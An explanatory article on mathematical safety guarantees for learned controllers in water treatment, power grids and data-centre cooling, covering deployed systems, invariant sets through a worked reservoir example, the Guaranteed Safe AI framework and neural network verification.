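# Provable safety guarantees for learned controllers in critical infrastructure

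## Learned controllers in power, water and other infrastructure

A learned controller is a program that operates physical equipment and is trained on data or in simulation instead of following rules written by an engineer. It is usually a neural network, though some water works use simpler statistical models. Power companies, water utilities and data-centre owners now use learned controllers to set voltages, chemical doses and cooling temperatures, mostly to save money and to react faster than a human operator can. A safety guarantee would be a mathematical proof that the equipment stays within acceptable limits, given stated assumptions about the equipment and its surroundings. Control theorists have long proved such guarantees for conventional controllers, but extending them to learned controllers is a younger field. The IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, a leading conference on control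 theory, has held dedicated sessions on learning-based control only since 2016.

### The control loop

Control engineers use the word plant for whatever physical system they are controlling, be it a grid, a reservoir or a treatment works. Sensors measure the plant, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and an actuator such as a valve, a pump or a breaker carries the command out. The plant changes, the sensors measure it again, and the loop repeats. In the notation of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, one turn of the loop is

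$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k, r_k).$$

In water treatment, for example, a controller might set the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt in river water clump together so that it settles or a filter catches it. The state $x_k$ is the condition of the water in every basin at step $k$. The measurement $y_k$ is the set of meter readings, including their error $v_k$. The command $u_k$ is the dose, $r_k$ is the target clarity, and the disturbance $w_k$ might be a storm upstream that muddies the river. The function $f$ describes how the water responds, and $\pi$ is the controller, also called a policy. The designer looks for a $\pi$ that keeps some cost low, such as the chemical bill, while respecting constraints $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$, such as a limit on the cloudiness of the treated water.

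In a conventional design, an engineer works out $\pi$ from what is known about $f$. In a learned controller, $\pi$ comes from training, often with $f$ only partly known. Two training procedures are common.

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The program tries an action and receives a numerical reward (high for clear water and a small dose, low for cloudy water), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more frequent. *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (2019) puts the number of trials needed in the thousands, too many to run on expensive pumps in continuous service. The project therefore fitted statistical models to the station's historical records and trained the algorithm on them. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the same approach to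 controlling airflow in its server halls. The Canadian company RL Core says in *RL Tune* that its product instead uses the plant's own data as the model, avoids an expensive simulator and learns from feedback on site.

Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce examples of good commands, supplied by a human expert or by an optimisation program too slow to run live, so it needs no trial and error.

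Neither reinforcement learning nor imitation guarantees safety by itself, so the proof has to come from something engineers add to the training. Schoellig and colleagues compare the main families of methods by the guarantees each can give, and they list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant. For imitation, they list guarantees that hold despite copying error only if the designer adds a safety margin or a step that changes an unacceptable command to an acceptable one.

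### Layers of control and protection

A power grid or waterworks runs many control loops at once, at different speeds. The fastest are automatic regulators, which hold one quantity at a target value, the setpoint, and often act within seconds or less. Examples include a generator's voltage regulator and the PID controller, a simple formula that reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Above them, control room operators choose the setpoints and start and stop machines, over minutes to hours. They work through SCADA, the software that gathers readings from the site and sends commands back. Planning is slower still. Kyushu Electric Power's *九州電力とグリッドが、AIを活用した需給計画最適化システムを共同開発・本格運用を開始しました* (2026) announces an AI system, in full use since April 2026, that draws up the utility's daily generation plan but does not control equipment in real time.

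Protection devices operate independently of the controllers. A relay measures current or voltage at one point and opens a breaker when the reading crosses a threshold. A float switch stops a pump before a tank overflows. Engineers keep these devices simple and separate so that a fault in the controller cannot disable them.

The controller's mistakes can still do harm despite this protection. Chubu Electric Power Grid's *適正な系統電圧維持に向けた取り組みについて* (2025), a paper on keeping grid voltage in range, warns that excessive voltage can damage equipment and lead protective devices to disconnect generators one after another. A controller that pushed the voltage too high could therefore contribute to a blackout even if every relay worked as designed.

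Learned components are mostly in the setpoint layer. RL Core describes its software as sitting on top of the existing control system and making small adjustments to setpoints, while the ordinary regulators underneath keep running. The program's authority differs from site to site.

The weakest form is advice, where the program proposes and an operator acts. LF Energy (2026), an open-source body for the power sector, scheduled a talk in September on a tool that combines grid analysis with reinforcement learning to suggest corrections after a fault. In closed-loop control within limits, the program sends commands straight to the equipment without individual approval, but the commands must stay inside bounds that people set beforehand. A learned program could also replace protection itself and decide when to trip a line. FAU's *Offline Reinforcement Learning on a Real-World Power Grid Control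 Problem* (2026), a student project at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, trained an agent to issue "trip" or "wait" decisions from voltage and current readings, but only on precomputed faults in a simulated network. None of the utilities in the next section describes handing that decision to a learned program.

### What is running in late 2026

Shin (2025), in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, reports that K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses AI systems at 43 metropolitan treatment works. The software analyses sensor data every one to five minutes and sets inlet valves, chemical doses and filter schedules across eight treatment steps. To dose coagulant, it first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, including heavy rainfall, high turbidity (cloudiness) and excessive algae. A regression model then predicts the dose, and the system injects it. The models Shin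 lists are tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour methods, not neural networks or reinforcement learning, and K-water fitted them to one to three years of operating data. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports that the software also switches pumps on and off, which is lower-level control than RL Core's software performs.

The Hwaseong water treatment works treats up to 260,000 cubic metres a day with 25 staff, and notes published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in the dosing as minimal. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports that the system adjusts to sudden turbidity after heavy rain without manual intervention. A delegation from the American Water Works Association (AWWA) toured the site, and AWWA (2025) also describes AI running the major processes.

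Neither Shin nor K-water's own description gives the permitted dose range or the conditions for an operator to take over. A utility of this size very likely has both, but an outsider cannot judge the system's safety without them. The benefits are also uncertain. Shin gives a 4% cut in chemicals for the first trial at Hwaseong, while Blue Dot Network lists 14% for the works. Daejeon, another Korean city, began full operation of its own system in May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*.

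Drayton Valley, an Alberta town of about 8,000 people, is a much smaller case, and the limits on its controller are better documented. This controller does come from reinforcement learning. The University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener, more efficient* (2020) describes the project's start as a small pilot installation inside the town's water works. The program now changes coagulant setpoints "within operator managed guardrails", according to RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, and adjusts how often the filters are washed, according to The Logic's *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports 13% less chemical use and 15% less water wasted in washing.

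Revan MacQueen, an engineer at RL Core, explains the company's guardrails in *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), a podcast summary from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Before an agent goes live, RL Core and the plant's operators agree on hard limits for chemical concentrations, pump speeds, equipment stress and the like. Operators stay in control throughout, which MacQueen says is necessary because things happen in these plants that the agent cannot handle by itself.

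His list mixes two kinds of limit, one much harder to enforce than the other. A pump speed is a command, $u_k$ in the notation above, and a line of code can cap it. A concentration in a basin is part of the state, $x_k$. It depends on earlier doses, the river and delays in the pipes, so software can keep it within bounds only by predicting what the plant will do next. Most of the mathematics of safe control concerns this harder kind.

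The clearest power-grid case is in Japan's Nagano region, where Chubu Electric Power Grid operates a long radial network and solar generation makes the voltage swing. Operators correct the voltage by adjusting transformer taps, generator voltages and compensators, which supply or absorb reactive power, the part of an alternating current that does no net work but raises or lowers voltage. The old method used generator setpoints that engineers had calculated for the most severe conditions, so the taps and compensators did most of the adjusting and wore out. *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026) describes the replacement, in operation since 16 May 2023. The company used an optimisation program to compute the best settings for the conditions recorded in a year of grid data, then used imitation learning to train models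 to reproduce those settings from live measurements.

It is less clear how much authority the Chubu system has. Fukuzawa and colleagues call the live half of their method "on-line control", but they describe the result as operators achieving optimal voltage control with the assistance of AI, which sounds more like advice than closed-loop control.

Data-centre cooling has the longest record. Google reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. The industry still repeats that figure, though Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such savings are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would save. More recently, Phaidra (2026), a Seattle company, has worked with CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI. Phaidra's agent reads the electrical load of the server racks and sends setpoints to the coolant distribution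 units before the heat reaches the fluid. The company claims 75% to 80% less temperature overshoot than with well-tuned PID controllers, based on its own tests with CoreWeave, and says the partners are extending the agents across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. The processors also protect themselves by slowing down when they overheat, so a bad setpoint results in lost computing time. This makes cooling a relatively safe place to try learned control, but a poor guide to how it would perform with drinking water.

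Many other projects in the news are at an earlier stage. Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* covers a Korean institute's demonstration of autonomous water treatment, and Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* covers a proof of concept that began in July 2026. Sandia National Laboratories, in the US, is testing AI voltage controls in its own facility, according to its article *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*. Aoki (2024), in *強化学習による電力系統の電圧・無効電力制御*, presents joint research with Chubu Electric on reinforcement learning for substation equipment, which is separate from the system running in Nagano. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid operation through its Genesis Mission.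 Such funding is weak evidence of what utilities will eventually install.

### Why anyone wants a proof

The deployments above have years of ordinary operation behind them, which is some evidence that they work, but that evidence is weakest for the conditions that matter most. A storm of a severity that comes once in fifty years on average has about a 6% chance of appearing in any given three years of records, and K-water's models had at most three years of records to learn from. Even a system with a model for heavy rain may have no training data on rain that heavy. Choi's *Control Room of the Future*, slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists extreme cases that the AI never trained on among the obstacles to using it in grid control rooms. The research organisation RAND likewise warns of erratic decisions in a natural disaster or other emergency that the training data represent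 poorly.

Some failures would not show up in any test of a single controller. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid while raising the number of operators equipped with AI. Performance held until adoption passed a certain point, then declined because operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those who had it. The study simulated whole operators, so it does not predict how a dosing agent will behave, but it suggests that a good record at one site may not carry over once many sites adopt the same technology.

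Engineers cannot test a controller against the worst case on the real system. No utility will send a contaminated river through a town's water works, or let a regional grid approach collapse, as a test. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that failures in infrastructure can do far more harm than failures in most software. A failed AI model at a bank may produce a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility may leave people without power or water. Engineers can simulate extreme events, but only the ones they think to include. A proof would cover every disturbance within a stated range, including those nobody has yet recorded, as long as the mathematical description of the plant is right.

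## What a proof of safety states

The mathematical description of the plant is only one of the things that a proof takes for granted. The rest become visible once an engineer writes the claim out in full. In the notation of the control loop, and supposing for now that the controller reads the state exactly, a safety guarantee has the form

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall w_0,\dots,w_{T-1} \in W:\quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \pi(x_k), w_k)\ \Rightarrow\ x_k \in S \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,T.$$

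The symbol $\forall$ means "for every". The state stays in the safe set $S$ for $T$ steps whenever the model $f$ starts in a state in the set $X_0$, the controller $\pi$ sets each command, and every disturbance is in the set $W$. This holds even if a saboteur picks the sequence of disturbances from $W$.

### A reservoir worked in full

A town reservoir makes a small enough example to check by hand. Let $x$ be the water level in metres and let each step last an hour. During the hour the pump adds $u$ metres and the town draws off $d$ metres, so the next level is

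$$x' = x + u - d.$$

The pump can add anything from 0 to 2. Demand, the disturbance, lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The level has to stay between 1 and 9, because above 9 the tank overflows and below 1 too little water is left to fight fires.

Researchers use the same model at larger scale. *GPU-accelerated stochastic predictive control of drinking water networks* (2016) gives the standard version, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + G_d d_k$, with one entry in $x$ for each tank and fixed bounds on tank volumes and pump flows. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), a set of shared test problems for verification software, includes one in which two pumping stations feed an elevated reservoir, with limits that likewise prevent overflow and preserve a firefighting reserve.

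The controller has to choose $u$ before it knows the hour's demand, so the choice must work at both extremes. If demand turns out to be 1.5, the level ends at $x + u - 1.5$, which is at least 1 only when $u \ge 2.5 - x$. If demand is 0.5, the level ends at $x + u - 0.5$, which is at most 9 only when $u \le 9.5 - x$. Demands in between give levels in between. Adding the pump's own limits, the permitted commands are

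$$\max(0,\ 2.5 - x)\ \le\ u\ \le\ \min(2,\ 9.5 - x).$$

At a level of 1, the pump must add between 1.5 and 2, and at a level of 9, it may add at most 0.5. Between 2.5 and 7.5, the rule allows any amount the pump can add.

This range is never empty when $x$ is in $[1, 9]$. The lower limit, $2.5 - x$, is highest at $x = 1$, where it is 1.5, within the pump's capacity. The upper limit, $9.5 - x$, is lowest at $x = 9$, where it is 0.5, still above zero. The upper limit also always exceeds the lower limit. So every level in $[1, 9]$ has a permitted command, and every permitted command keeps the level in $[1, 9]$ for the next hour. By induction, a level that starts in $[1, 9]$ stays there forever.

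Control theorists call $[1, 9]$ a robust controlled invariant set, usually shortened to invariant set, because some controller can keep the state inside it despite any disturbance within the allowed bounds. The idea is central to the field because constraints can hold for all time under bounded disturbances if and only if the state lies in such a set, as *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* explains.

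The argument holds however the controller picks its command. The guarantee covers a neural network trained to buy cheap night-time electricity if the network's output lies between $2.5 - x$ and $9.5 - x$, and within the pump's limits, for every $x$ from 1 to 9. The proof therefore reduces safety at all future times to a condition on the controller's output at a single step.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

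Suppose now that the level is exactly 1 and the controller follows the rule.

A burst main raises the hour's demand to 2.5. Even with the pump at full power, the level ends at $1 + 2 - 2.5 = 0.5$.

Demand may instead stay within bounds while wear has cut the pump's capacity to 1.2. The controller commands at least 1.5, but the pump delivers only 1.2. With demand at 1.5, the level ends at 0.7.

The level can also end at 0.7 if the pump works correctly but the level sensor reads 0.3 too high. The controller then receives a reading of 1.3 instead of 1.0 and calculates a minimum command of $2.5 - 1.3 = 1.2$. A controller trained to save electricity will often choose a command close to this minimum. If it commands 1.2 and demand is 1.5, the level ends at $1.0 + 1.2 - 1.5 = 0.7$.

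The theorem is still true, but its assumptions no longer hold, so it guarantees nothing about the level.

Some of these failures are much easier to repair than others. If readings may be wrong by up to 0.3 in either direction, the engineer changes the rule to keep $u$ between $2.8 - y$ and $9.2 - y$ for a reading $y$, running the pump at full power or switching it off where it cannot meet those limits. This makes the range $[1, 9]$ invariant again. At the false reading of 1.3, the new rule sets a minimum $u$ of 1.5, which is enough.

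No rule can compensate for the worn pump indefinitely. If demand stays at 1.5 while the pump adds at most 1.2, the level drops by at least 0.3 every hour, so no part of the safe range is invariant. A guarantee for a limited time is still possible. From a level of 5, full pumping keeps the reservoir in range for 13 hours even if demand stays at its peak, which might be long enough to fetch a spare pump.

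For demand, the threshold is 2. The proof can cover any peak up to the pump's capacity, but a long enough peak above that drains the tank whether a person or a machine controls the pump. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) generalizes this to linear models with limited inputs. It derives conditions under which a scaled-up disturbance set leaves no invariant set, and therefore no controller that could keep the state in range.

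### What each symbol leaves out

In their review *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that the formal problem captures. Each symbol in the guarantee can fail to capture something relevant.

The set of starting states, $X_0$, can be the whole safe range in the reservoir example. Usually it has to be smaller, because a plant can be within its limits when no control action can keep it there. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) uses a sliding mass as its test case, with position and speed both confined to between −2 and 2, a thrust of up to 1 and a disturbance of up to 0.5. If the mass is moving toward the edge at a speed of 1, it needs half a unit of distance to stop under full thrust, but a whole unit if the disturbance cancels half the thrust. If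 it starts any closer to the edge than that, it will overshoot, even though its starting position is permitted. The set of safe starting states therefore shrinks as the disturbance grows. The same problem occurs in water treatment when badly dosed water is already in the basins and will reach the outlet whatever the controller does.

*Controlled invariant sets* (2021) recommends starting the system inside an invariant set, but finding one is hard for a real network. The paper notes that the standard method for computing the largest such set scales poorly with the number of state variables and may never finish.

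Somebody also has to choose $W$. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) compares a simplified model with simulation data and makes the model-error set just large enough to include every error in the sample. It fits the demand set to real demand data in a similar way. A set built like this contains the data it was fitted to, but the proof cannot show that it will contain the demand during a heatwave next summer.

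Making $W$ very large doesn't solve the problem, because it restricts the controller. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes the need for a bound tight enough to leave the controller some freedom but wide enough to capture the unknown dynamics. If the reservoir's engineer widens the assumed demand range to between 0 and 2, the controller has no choice at the extreme levels. It must pump at full capacity at a level of 1 and stop the pump at 9.

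The order of "every" and "some" also matters, because it determines whether the controller must choose a command before knowing the disturbance. *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2020) defines an invariant set by requiring that, for every state, some command works for every disturbance. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) states explicitly that the disturbance may react to the current command, while the controller does not know the current disturbance. A controller that knew each hour's demand in advance could hold the reservoir inside a band only 0.7 wide by pumping exactly what the town draws. Without that knowledge, no single command suits demands of both 0.5 and 1.5 in so narrow a band, so a proof with an unstated assumption of perfect demand forecasts gives a much weaker guarantee than it appears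 to.

The model $f$ omits most of the detail of the town's water network. Water flows through pipes according to nonlinear equations that depend on pressure and on demand at every junction. *Economic Predictive Control with Periodic Horizon for Water Distribution Networks* (2023) replaces those equations with linear approximations for the tank levels and states that no linear model can capture the full dynamics of a large network. It reports that the controller compensated well enough to respect the constraints in the researchers' runs, but this does not prove that it would do so in others. The model also contains estimated parameters, such as the cross-section of a tank. The definition of robust safety in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) is valid only for the true values of such parameters. A designer who knows only a range can prove safety for the worst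 case within it, but has to accept more conservative control.

A model can also leave out what happens between time steps. *Uncertainty-aware demand management of water distribution networks in deregulated energy markets* (2019) says that the layer that plans pumping in a water network may update its decisions only once an hour. The pump-scheduling method above assumes that pumping and demand stay constant between samples. Suppose instead that the reservoir starts at 1 metre, the pump adds 2 metres an hour, and the town draws all of the hour's 1.5 metres in the first 20 minutes. The level falls to about 0.17 metres, then recovers to 1.5 by the end of the hour. An hourly model includes only the starting and final levels, so it omits the dip.

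The controller $\pi$ is one fixed function. RL Core's product keeps learning on site, and each update makes a new $\pi$ that a proof about the old one does not cover. The reservoir argument, by contrast, covers every controller that obeys the permitted range, including retrained ones.

The safe set $S$ reflects only the requirements that someone wrote down. A reservoir whose level stays at 9 all summer satisfies the specification even if the water goes stale. The guarantee also covers only the period set by $T$.

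### Safety, stability and performance

Safety, stability and performance are separate properties of a controller, and each needs its own proof. Constraints define safety, and the cost function that the designer tries to minimize measures performance. Brunke and colleagues list stability as one of the safety constraints, but it differs from a limit on the state because it requires the system to stay close to a target or converge to it.

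A reservoir controller that fills the tank to 8 on cheap night-time power and lets it fall to 3 by day can be safe even though the level never settles. Another controller might settle the level at 1.2 under average demand, where it orders 1 metre an hour. This controller is stable but unsafe, because the first peak hour takes the level to 0.7. A controller that always keeps the tank as full as the rule permits is safe but makes no use of cheap electricity.

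A controller for infrastructure usually has to keep performing in order to be safe. With the pump off, six hours of peak demand empty the full reservoir. In some other machines, designers can easily get safety by sacrificing performance, since a warehouse robot that stands still won't hit anyone. The lack of that option is one reason safety is harder to prove for water and power systems.

### Stronger and weaker guarantees

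Many guarantees in the literature are weaker than the reservoir's. The common forms, from strongest to weakest, are a proof for all cases, a proved bound on a probability, an estimate that converges with more computation, a limit on average cost, and a pass rate on tests. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online reply to sceptics of formal guarantees for AI, describes the first three. Brunke and colleagues use a coarser scale of hard, probabilistic and soft constraints, and count limits on average cost as soft.

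Suppose a reservoir controller always orders an inflow of 1, which equals the average demand. No proof can show that it is safe in all cases, because nine hours of demand at 1.5 would lower the level from 5 to 0.5, which breaks the rule.

A claim about probability is still possible, but the model now needs odds as well as a range. Let each hour's demand be independent of the others and evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5. Starting from 5, the level leaves the safe range only if the hourly surpluses and shortfalls add up to more than 4 in one direction. Each has a variance of 1/12, and Kolmogorov's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, bounds the chance of this happening at any point in a day:

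$$P(\text{level leaves } [1,9] \text{ within 24 hours})\ \le\ \frac{24 \times \tfrac{1}{12}}{4^2} = 12.5\%.$$

The actual chance under these odds is below 1%. The bound is sound, meaning the true figure cannot exceed it, but it is not precise. It also depends entirely on the odds. On a hot day, one hour of high demand tends to follow another, so the independence assumption fails and a run of nine peak hours is no longer very unlikely.

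Simulation gives a more precise figure with weaker support. An engineer can simulate the same day many thousands of times, and the proportion of runs that fail will approach the true chance of failure as the runs accumulate. The reply to sceptics concedes that the estimate may at any point have missed some route to failure, although it becomes more trustworthy with more computation. Statisticians can attach error margins to such estimates after a finite number of runs.

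Any claim about probability needs a stated time period. Brunke and colleagues write their probabilistic constraint for each time step separately. A 99.9% chance of being in range each hour still allows an average of almost nine hours out of range per year. The controller that always orders 1 keeps the level in range on more than 99% of simulated days, but the level leaves the range in about half of simulated weeks.

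A limit on average cost has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k, w_k)\right] \le b,$$

where $c$ might count the hours out of range and $b$ is the number that the designer will tolerate. A limit of one bad hour a year on average admits a controller that fails for a hundred hours in one year out of a hundred. How weak this is depends on $b$. The chance of any bad hour at all can never exceed the average number of bad hours, so a proved average of 0.01 would imply a probability bound of 1%.

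A pass rate on tests describes a controller's behavior only on those tests, unless someone adds an argument that they resemble the conditions the plant will face. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues that incorrect AI-written software is less likely to get past a trusted proof checker than a test suite, because the code has to be correct in all cases.

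The ranking compares claims by their form, taking each claim's model as given. Ten years of good readings from a real waterworks may well deserve more trust than a proof that covers every case in a bad model of it.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach from control engineering to AI systems in general. The position paper argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, and proposes giving such systems a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier checks the system against the specification within the model.

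In the symbols used here, their formal definition treats these as functions:

$$m: X \times U \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(Y \times X)), \qquad \psi: \Pi \times M \to [0,1], \qquad V_\psi: \Pi \times M \to \mathcal{P}([0,1]).$$

The world model $m$ takes a state and a command and returns a set of probability distributions over the next reading and the next state. The specification $\psi$ gives a controller within a world model a score from 0 to 1. The verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that score and may return a range instead of a single number. A guaranteed safe AI system consists of a controller, a world model, a specification and a verifier whose result falls in a permitted set.

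The reservoir fits the definition. Its world model is the level equation with demand anywhere in $[0.5, 1.5]$. The specification gives a score of 1 if the level always stays in $[1, 9]$ and 0 otherwise. The verifier is the short induction argument, which returns 1.

The model returns a set of distributions because engineers face two kinds of uncertainty. They may know the probability of each outcome, as with the evenly spread demand above, or only the range of possible outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using only a range for human behaviour, which nobody can predict both accurately and transparently. The reservoir model already does this by assuming a limit on how much water people use, without predicting when they use it. The reply to sceptics calls such a model a sound over-approximation. It is loose enough to include everything the plant can do, so a claim such as "the temperature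 stays below 50" can be correct without giving the exact temperature.

The plain-language definition adds three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a probability bound, an asymptotic guarantee (one that holds as computation grows without limit) or something comparable. The world model should include "all potential future effects" of the system and its environment relevant to the specification, over-approximating them where feasible.

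Dalrymple and colleagues also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are independent, so level 3 in one column of this table does not correspond to level 3 in the next.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges rely on intuition and preference | Ad hoc tests |
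| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Formally verified abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic with neural components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
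| 5 | No model; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and humans audit | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Estimate that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with the search of level 5 |
| 8 | | | Level 7 with known coverage after a finite time |
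| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

By these scales the reservoir's verifier is at level 10 and its specification is at level 3. Its world model is at level 3 at best, because an engineer can audit the level equation but nobody has proved that it soundly represents the town's pipes. A high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another, so the level 10 verifier did not catch the burst main, the worn pump or the faulty sensor.

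Many learned controllers train in a simulator fitted to a plant's records. Such a simulator would be a level 1 world model. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a world model's safety does not follow from its predictive accuracy alone.

The label "guaranteed safe" is loose. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition also includes asymptotic guarantees, which belong at levels 6 and 7. A vendor could therefore call a product "guaranteed safe" based on an estimate that becomes reliable only with unlimited computation. Buyers should ask for the level of each component.

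The condition about future effects is the most demanding part of the definition. For the reservoir, it would require a model of everything that can change the level: bursts, pump wear, sensor faults, power cuts, and an operator opening the wrong valve. The verifier cannot check that this list is complete, because it works only inside the model. A narrow specification makes the condition easier to meet, because the model can omit effects that are irrelevant to the specification. If the specification covers only the level, the engineer can ignore water quality and still satisfy the definition. The main dispute about the framework is whether anyone can meet the condition for a complex physical plant.

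Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to include some uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a controller proved safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong each hour, this lower bound is 99.8% over a day and about 42% over a year. The true probability could be much higher, because many modelling errors do no harm, but the proof guarantees only the lower bound. Because the bound falls over time, short guarantees are preferable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period and moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again before the period ends. A waterworks cannot simply switch off, so it needs a backup controller for that safe mode.

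ARIA has been the framework's main sponsor, through a programme that Dalrymple directed and that now has £59m in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to demonstrate AI under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through verified gatekeepers. In November 2025 ARIA broadened the work from the control of physical systems to proof tools for software and hardware in general. The leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which would protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems without changing their controllers.

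In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple has also lowered his expectations. He told The Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

The revised thesis still lists water and wastewater operations among its possible applications. It suggests writing specifications as limits on the probability of harm relative to a baseline, such as the system doing nothing. That baseline would be far too lenient for a reservoir, which runs dry if nobody pumps, so a utility would have to use its existing controller as the baseline instead. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need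 to audit carefully.

Safety proofs for neural networks remain difficult. Ammann writes that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable. The programme hopes to use certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that a computer may take a long time to find but a small trusted program can check quickly.

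## Proving a trained neural controller safe

The reservoir calculation reduced safety to checking that the controller's command stays between the two limits at every level from 1 to 9 metres. If the controller was written by hand, an engineer may be able to check this by reading the code. If it is a neural network, the engineer can test a million levels and still miss one where the command goes outside the limits. A neural network verifier is software that covers all inputs at once by computing bounds on the network's output.

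### Bounds on the network alone

A common building block of neural networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Two of them make a network small enough to verify by hand:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [0,1].$$

Suppose that safety requires $y \le 0$.

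Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the second ReLU's output. Subtracting gives $-2 \le y \le 1$, which is true but too loose to prove the requirement. For $y$ to reach 1, the first ReLU would have to output 1, which requires $x_1 = 1$, and the second would have to output 0, which requires $x_1 = 0$. Interval arithmetic doesn't detect this contradiction because it tracks only the range of each quantity, not how the quantities depend on each other.

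Linear bounds keep some of that dependence. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ never exceeds the line $(z+1)/2$. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the second ReLU passes it straight through. Therefore

$$y \le \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} - (x_1 + x_2) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{3x_2}{2} \le \frac{1}{2}.$$

Branch-and-bound closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1 \le x_2$, the first ReLU outputs zero and $y = -(x_1 + x_2) \le 0$. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, it outputs $x_1 - x_2$ and $y = -2x_2 \le 0$. These cases cover every input, so $y \le 0$ everywhere.

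The verifier could instead cut the input square into smaller squares and keep using intervals. Squares with sides of 1/2 prove $y \le 1/2$ and squares with sides of 1/4 prove $y \le 1/4$, but no finite number of squares proves $y \le 0$, because $y$ equals 0 along the whole edge where $x_2 = 0$. A requirement with some slack is much easier to prove, and 10,000 squares are enough for $y \le 0.01$.

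Each ReLU whose input might have either sign can double the number of cases, so fifty of them could produce about $10^{15}$ cases at worst. Good bounds usually avoid most of this work by showing that some ReLUs, like the second one above, never switch, and by letting the verifier drop a case as soon as the bound meets the requirement.

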